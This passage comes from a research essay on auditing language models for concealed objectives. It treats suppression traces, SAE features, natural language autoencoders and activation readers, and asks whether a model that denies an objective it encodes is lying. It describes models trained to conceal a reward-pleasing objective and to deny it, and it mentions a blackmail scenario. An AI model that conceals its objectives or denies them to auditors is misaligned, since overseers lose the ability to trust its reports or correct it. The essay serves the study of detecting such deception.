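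Suppression may leave traces. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. A model that lacks access has nothing to suppress, so such traces could help distinguish withheld knowledge from missing access. The researchers caution that they have not shown that the failed attempt at suppression produces these words, since the instruction alone might do so.

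An independent researcher looked for similar traces in the Llama version of the reward-pleasing model, using 3,573 pairs of answers from its secrecy training. In each pair, one answer to a prompt confesses and the other conceals. The researcher ran the model over the answers, averaged its activations at one layer, and compared the activity of 65,536 SAE features between the two kinds of answer. The researcher counted 43 features that were more active on the concealing answers after a correction for the number of comparisons. That count may not be exact, because one of the five features listed as examples misses the stated threshold.

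These features distinguish two kinds of text, but that doesn't show that they identify concealment. The model only read finished answers without the questions, and the difference vanished when the researcher included the whole conversation. One of the features responds to stock phrases about being an AI language model, and another to openings that compliment the user on an excellent question. The original Llama, which has no secret, also showed part of the difference, and for one feature it showed a larger difference than the trained model. The researcher presents the results as correlations in a single model organism, at a single layer, and makes no causal claim. Even a causal result would not settle whether the model withholds knowledge of its objective or lacks access to it, since a model without access could produce the same stock phrases. Researchers could use these features in the test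 in the last row of the table, by reducing their activation while the model answers a question about its goals and checking whether true reports appear.

They would also have to count false confessions. In AuditBench, adding a direction associated with honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have. Ferrara cites Hahami and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B's apparent ability to detect injected concepts could come from a general shift towards answering "yes". An intervention that lowers $k$ for every possible confession will elicit both true and false ones. A yes-or-no question can't distinguish them, so the model should have to say what the objective is.

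### What a true report is worth

The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers have an intervention that weakens suppression, and have tried it on models that they know to be concealing an objective. These models name the objective in 40% of their answers. Control models without the objective, given the same intervention and the same question, name it in 5%. An auditor then applies the intervention to a new model and asks once, and the model names the objective. The likelihood ratio is

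$$\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{concealing})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{control})}=\frac{0.40}{0.05}=8.$$

If the auditor had thought there was a 20% chance that the model was concealing this objective, the odds were 1 to 4. One true report multiplies those odds by 8, making them 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. That is a considerable increase, but it still leaves about a 33% chance that the model wasn't concealing the objective.

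Silence would give the auditor much less information. Concealing models stay silent in 60% of answers and controls in 95%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.63, so silence lowers the probability of concealment only from 20% to 14%. Researchers would need an intervention that works on nearly all concealing models to make silence informative. If it drew true reports from 95% of them, one silent answer would lower the probability to about 1%. Failed attempts to elicit an objective are therefore weak evidence about access unless the same methods have succeeded elsewhere.

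An auditor who asks the same model ten times can't multiply the ten ratios together, because the answers aren't independent. Whatever makes a control model name the objective once is likely to make it do so again.

The calculation depends on the 5%, which in turn depends on the choice of control. Suppose the suspect model had read thousands of documents about the objective and the controls had not. A new control that had read the documents but never learned to pursue the objective might name it in 20% of answers. The ratio would then be 2, and the auditor's probability would be only 33%. The same doubt applies to the comparison model for the reward-pleasing Haiku.

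The control also stands in for a model that has the objective but lacks access to it, on the assumption that such a model would do no better than chance. This assumption fails if the model can infer its objective from its own behaviour. For example, a model that has put chocolate in several recipes might guess the reason, as any reader could. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking in a fresh conversation, or by showing the same transcript to another model and measuring how often it guesses correctly. If the original model does no better than the other one, its report doesn't show that it has access to its own internal states.

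### Models trained to read activations

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The model being studied doesn't write these descriptions, although a sentence such as "the model wants a high score from its grader" looks much more like a report than a probe's output or a list of words does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in 2026. As Šekrst and Geld explain, an NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of the vector for a word and writes a description of four or five short fragments. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the description and produces a vector $\hat h$. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover $h$.

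The score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The NLAs for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8, which is impressive for a few fragments of English. Nothing in the formula requires those fragments to be readable, so training starts from summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style.

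Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, removing the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Similarly, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both pick out Texas, but only the second phrase explains how a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

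Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested part of this by removing individual claims from descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, which supports the method, but the trend was noisy. False claims on related subjects also helped more than false claims on unrelated ones, as we would expect if words raise the score by being near the right subject. All the claims tested were about the text the model had read, whereas an auditor looking for an objective needs claims about what the model was doing or why.

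The score also doesn't reliably show whether the model could report what is in the description. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about 10% of the variance, so a description could in principle score 0.8 and capture none of that part. Its content about an objective could also come entirely from the remainder, which had little effect on the model's own answers when Gurnee and colleagues split their concept vectors.

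Even a true description shows only that the activation contains enough information for some language model to state the objective. Let $g$ be the original model's later computations and $r$ the verbalizer's, so that the model's answer is $g(h)$ and the description is $r(h)$. Researchers trained $r$ to put $h$ into words, while $g$ comes from the original model unchanged. In the two-number model from earlier, a verbalizer trained on $(a,b)$ could learn to write "$b$ is positive", even though the model answers every question from $a$ alone. A probe's success has the same limitation, but a probe also requires someone to choose the label beforehand.

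Depth widens the difference between the verbalizer and the original model. The NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the original, so only the last third of its layers can use what appears there. The verbalizer receives the same vector at its first layer and can process it with the whole network, using weights adapted to the task. It might therefore complete reasoning that the original has too few remaining layers to finish.

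An NLA's verbalizer may also contribute knowledge of its own, because it is a complete language model and can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an auditing agent with an NLA identified the reward-pleasing model's objective without access to the training data, which earlier auditors with SAEs had not managed. This is good evidence that the NLA helps auditors form the right hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take it as evidence that the NLA draws out what the model knows, but a verbalizer that has learned about flaws in reward models might recognise a strange recipe and supply the explanation itself. Giving the verbalizer activations from a control model that wrote the same recipe would show how often this happens.

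Auditors could use an NLA to test whether the original model has access to an objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA description in which Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and changed the word to "mouse". They reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference between the two to the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Auditors could edit a description of an objective in the same way and add the difference while the original model answers a question about its goals. If the model's answer changes to match the edit, and a control's answer changes less, then the edited content can affect what the model says about its goals. This evidence would come from the original model's answers, with the NLA's description used only as a hypothesis.

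A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that receives an activation and a question about it, and is trained on examples with known answers. An auditor can ask it directly whether an activation involves a hidden goal, but a leading question can prompt the oracle to agree, as it can the original model. Gurnee and colleagues note that tools that describe activations in free text can express relations that the J-lens misses, but require more resources and carry a greater risk of fabrication.

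They also built a reader called the oracle lens, which comes closer to testing access. It can describe an activation only with phrases whose directions they derived from moments when the model was about to say such things. In the blackmail scenario, at the time stamp of an email announcing that the company would wipe the AI system, the lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion." When the researchers let the model continue from that point, it wrote only the rest of the time stamp. Restricting the lens to these phrases makes it more likely that what it finds is in a format the model can put into words. The restriction also limits how much the phrases can explain, to about 31% of the variance on a rescaled measure. The researchers suspect that the lens's descriptions contain fewer fabrications than an NLA's, but they did not ask the model about the email and compare its answer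 with the lens's output.

Training the original model to be candid raises the same doubt as training a reader, since either may create the connection it seems to reveal. Li and colleagues' controls are evidence against this in their study. The training examples contained no objectives, and afterwards the model claimed a hidden objective in at most 1% of the runs that had none. The model could also already read and follow the objective in its instructions, so the training probably revealed an existing ability. With Ferrara's add-on weights, models learned to name the states in the training data and almost no others, which looks much more like a new ability.

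## Is a model lying when it denies an objective it encodes?

A false statement can be an honest mistake. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which people lie when they tell someone something they believe to be false and intend that person to believe it. The statement itself may be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied.

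So a model that denies an objective it has is lying only if it believes it has that objective. The definition also excludes some misleading answers. Suppose Mary went out with her ex-boyfriend last night. When John asks whether she has seen him this week, she replies, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks. She misleads John without lying to him. The reward-pleasing model may do the same when it says that chocolate adds depth of flavour, which is often true. A flat "no" when asked whether it tries to please reward models is more likely to be a lie.

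AI researchers disagree about how much of the traditional definition to keep. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) drops the intention and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) assumes neither intention nor belief, and defines deception by features of the output, such as misrepresenting facts. This definition is convenient for monitoring, but it puts a model that has no access to its objective in the same category as one that withholds it.

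*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes lying from hallucination by whether the model knows the true answer. Researchers can check whether a model knows a capital city by asking when it has no incentive to lie. With a hidden objective, they are still trying to find out whether the model knows the answer. *Telling FIBS* distinguishes between falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript alone and those that depend on what training has taught the model to believe. The transcript is enough if the instructions say to book only American Airlines flights and the model denies having such a rule, but not if the model denies an objective that exists only in its weights.

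### Having an aim and believing that one has it

Having an objective is different from believing that one has it. In the earlier formula, an agent that pursues an objective chooses its action using only $U$, its ranking of outcomes, and $P$, the probabilities of those outcomes. Let $B$ be the statement "I rank outcomes by $U$". An agent believes it has the objective if $P(B)$ is high, but $P(B)$ doesn't appear in the formula. A model could therefore choose by $U$ while giving $B$ a probability near zero, and it would then be sincere in denying the objective.

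This becomes less plausible if the model has to plan far ahead. A customer-service model that prepares today for a conversation next month needs to predict what it will do then, and its own objective is a good basis for that prediction. Representing $B$ is therefore useful to it in a way that it isn't for a model answering single questions.

People seem to act on motives that they don't report. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Valins and Ray on people who were afraid of snakes. The participants watched slides of snakes, and slides of the word "shock" that came with an electric shock, while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. It sped up for the shock slides but never for the snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were meaningless, but they didn't report less fear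 of snakes.

In most of the comparable studies that Nisbett and Wilson found, people's behaviour or bodily responses changed, but their verbal reports did not differ significantly. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the investigators how closely reports and behaviour were correlated. Three still had the data, and the correlation was near zero in each case. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain themselves using everyday theories of cause and effect, and are right when the theory happens to fit.

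If they are correct, a person can sincerely deny a motive that guides their behaviour. However, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review was selective and that the data do not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter hopes to see. Someone might approach the snake because the experimenter seems to expect it, in which case their fear would be unchanged and their report of it accurate.

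The comparison with a model is also weak because Valins and Ray had to infer the changed motive from behaviour, whereas researchers can alter a model's internal state and observe the effects. Nobody had penalised the participants for admitting that they were less afraid, so we can presume that they were sincere, which we can't do for a model that Anthropic trained never to admit its objective.

### When guiding behaviour is enough

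Even if a model represents that it has the objective, philosophers disagree about whether a state must do more than carry information and guide behaviour to count as a belief. Gilbert Harman takes the most permissive view, in an argument that Stich (1978) reconstructs and rejects in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. Harman holds that perception is a chain of inferences starting at the retina and that only beliefs can take part in inference, so even the stimulation of the retina is a belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* defends the related but less extreme view that non-verbal states are as good candidates for belief as verbal ones, because both meet the usual criteria imperfectly.

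Even on Harman's view, a state must have some effect to count as a belief, so a successful probe would not establish that the model has one. Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans much as interpretability researchers train probes, and they have had the same dispute. According to *Canonical template tracking*, a paper on such methods, decoding above chance reveals the content of the brain's representations. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call the claim that decodable information is represented the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

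Their best examples come from parts of the brain that scientists already understand fairly well. In the primary visual cortex, cells that respond to lines at a particular angle are grouped in columns too fine for a typical scanner to resolve. Classifiers can still use the scans to identify which angle a person is looking at. They may be using slight biases in how the scanner samples the columns, or activity caused by the edges of the image, and the brain may not use either. The results for motion are harder to explain. Classifiers decode its direction better from the primary visual cortex than from a region called MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

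Researchers can record every number in a language model's activations exactly, so they don't have the measurement problem that scanners have. But a probe can still find information that later layers ignore, as one did with the starts of phrases in BERT. Researchers' larger advantage is that they can intervene precisely on the model. Harding proposes using such interventions to test whether a system uses the information a probe finds.

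An intervention can leave the content of a supposed belief uncertain, as it can with SAE features. Šekrst and Geld discuss a state that a natural language autoencoder described as Claude's belief that someone was testing it. Steering the model, or editing prompts to make them more realistic, changed the reading as expected. But a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would have responded the same way.

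### Why isolated information may not be belief

Stich thinks Harman's view erases a real psychological difference between believing a rule and merely storing it. Speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules, so something in them presumably stores the rules. Suppose your brain stores a certain rule, and you are convinced that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you believed the rule, you would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but merely storing it won't lead you to that conclusion.

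Stich calls states like the stored rule subdoxastic, meaning that they help produce beliefs without being beliefs. People can normally report their beliefs and combine almost any of them with others to reach new conclusions, but subdoxastic states lack both features. Qwen's prior-entity slot looks subdoxastic on both counts, since the model uses it for a few particular tasks and not to state the trait.

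The Chomsky example suggests a test for models. Researchers could tell a model that any assistant that tries to please reward models should end its answer with the date. A model that believes it has this aim may add the date without mentioning the aim. A model that pursues the aim without that belief would have no reason to add it. Researchers could compare the result with how often a control model adds the date. A missing date would be little evidence that the model lacks the belief, because a model that had learned secrecy might leave out the date for the same reason that it denies the objective.

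Stich allows an exception for states that something actively blocks a person from accessing, which he accepts we might call beliefs. Psychoanalysts think unconscious beliefs are blocked in this way, though Stich has doubts about psychoanalysis. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are inaccessible by nature. On his account, finding a component that suppresses true reports would be evidence that the model believes it has the objective, as well as evidence that it conceals it.

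Stich also discusses an experiment in which the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks the question would have caused them to form a new belief, using information that had been subdoxastic until then. The model that broke its lines at the right width, but represented the number in its J-space only when someone asked, may be similar. If an objective behaves this way, a model that doesn't mention it is not hiding a belief. But a denial is harder to excuse once the question has put the objective into a form the model can report.

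A state might also have one of Stich's two characteristics without the other. A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a rule of syntax is true but not to draw conclusions from it. A model could resemble this person if training had taught it to recite "I try to please reward models". The report would be true but would have no connection to the rest of what the model does.

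### What blindsight shows

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, offers a more flexible account of access. He calls a state access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. These three conditions are sufficient together, but Block considers speech the least important because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He distinguishes access consciousness from experience, or what it is like to be in a state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues borrow the notion of access and take no position on whether models experience anything.

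Block's main example is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people with an area of their visual field in which they say they see nothing. If an experimenter shows a line there and insists on a guess, some of them can reliably say whether it is vertical or horizontal. They can also correctly shape a hand to grasp an object they say they can't see. But they don't use the information unprompted. Block cites the observation that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, though he notes that patients probably couldn't make out a glass there anyway.

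He defines access so that these guesses don't count, but admits that other definitions are possible. The patient can't reason from the line's direction until they hear their own guess and believe it. Similarly, a language model that writes down a guess about itself can then reason from the text.

In blindsight, information can determine a patient's answers even though the patient sincerely denies seeing anything. The denial may still be true, because "I saw nothing" describes the patient's experience and makes no claim about whether a line was there. A model that denies having an objective is making a claim about the objective itself, so the denial is false if the model has it.

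In blindsight, the brain damage is also evidence of missing access, and it doesn't depend on what patients say. A language model has no such damage unless researchers cause it, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they disabled attention heads. Forced choices also help patients much more than they helped Ferrara's models, which almost never picked "pain" from a short list while he injected what he took to be a pain direction.

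Block also imagines "superblindsight", in which a patient learns to prompt their own guesses until the information simply comes to mind. The patient would then have access to the information and could reason from it. Training a model to be candid might likewise give it access that the original model lacked.

### Standards made for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on models. To find out how likely someone thinks a claim is, a researcher can pay them $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false, where $x$ is the probability they announce. If their real probability is $p$, they expect to receive

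$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2]+(1-p)(1-x^2).$$

The derivative of the expected payment with respect to $x$ is $2(p-x)$, so the person being paid does best by announcing $x=p$. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it. A model that seeks high scores might care about a score, but researchers could award it only if they already knew whether the model has the objective.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a way the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks when choosing what to write. An auditor would then have to find that the model marks the sentence "I try to please reward models" as true, not just that the word "reward" appears in an activation.

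They propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** it gives a sentence and its negation opposite values, and gives paraphrases the same value.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

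A probe can accurately separate true statements from false ones without detecting truth itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did this with high accuracy, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. In statements about a model itself, truth could easily coincide with what assistants usually say about themselves. A probe might learn to detect the usual answer instead, and would then fail when a model has a hidden objective, because the usual answer would be false.

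If a model represented truth the same way across subjects, researchers could train a probe on facts about cities and apply it to the model's aims, where they don't know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against this uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A probe that works on cities may therefore fail on "I try to please reward models". Researchers can test it on such statements only in models whose objectives they already know.

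The use condition could help distinguish a model's aim from its belief about that aim. Suppose researchers push the model's representation of "I try to please reward models" towards false. If the model stops adding chocolate to recipes, they have probably disturbed the aim. If it keeps adding chocolate but no longer predicts that it will, they have changed what it believes about itself.

### One denial under each account

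Suppose a user asks the reward-pleasing model whether it tries to score well with reward models, and the model says no. The table shows whether the model believes it has this aim, depending on what happens inside it and what counts as belief.

| What happens inside the model | Guiding behaviour is enough | Belief needs both inference and report | Inference matters more than report |
|---|---|---|---|
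| It pursues the aim but represents nothing about having it | No | No | No |
| It represents that it has the aim, but uses this in only a few tasks | Yes | No | No |
| It can reason from the fact that it has the aim, but can't put it into words | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| It can reason from this fact and could state it, but training makes it deny it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns follow Stich and Block, although Block is defining access and uses belief only as a typical example of it. Herrmann and Levinstein would treat belief as a matter of degree. Their conditions for belief don't include reporting it, so they could say that the model in the third row believes almost as fully as the one in the fourth.

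The accounts therefore disagree only about the two middle rows. In its mock private note, the model seems to reason from its own aim, which is some evidence for the last row, though it may have been repeating its training documents.

Under the traditional definition, even the denial in the last row is a lie only if the model intends the user to believe it. Some philosophers reject this requirement, as *Lying and Deception* notes. The requirement matters here because training may have rewarded the denial regardless of what the user came to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model might therefore deny the objective because the Assistant it is playing would deny it, as an actor says a line.

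One way to test whether a model intends to deceive is to question it when deception would be pointless. The Llama version of the reward-pleasing model hardly ever admitted its objective, even to questioners who already knew it. A model intent on deceiving might do the same, but so would a model that had learned to give one answer to every question about its goals. If the model believed that answer was false, *Telling FIBS* would still count it as a knowing falsehood, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.
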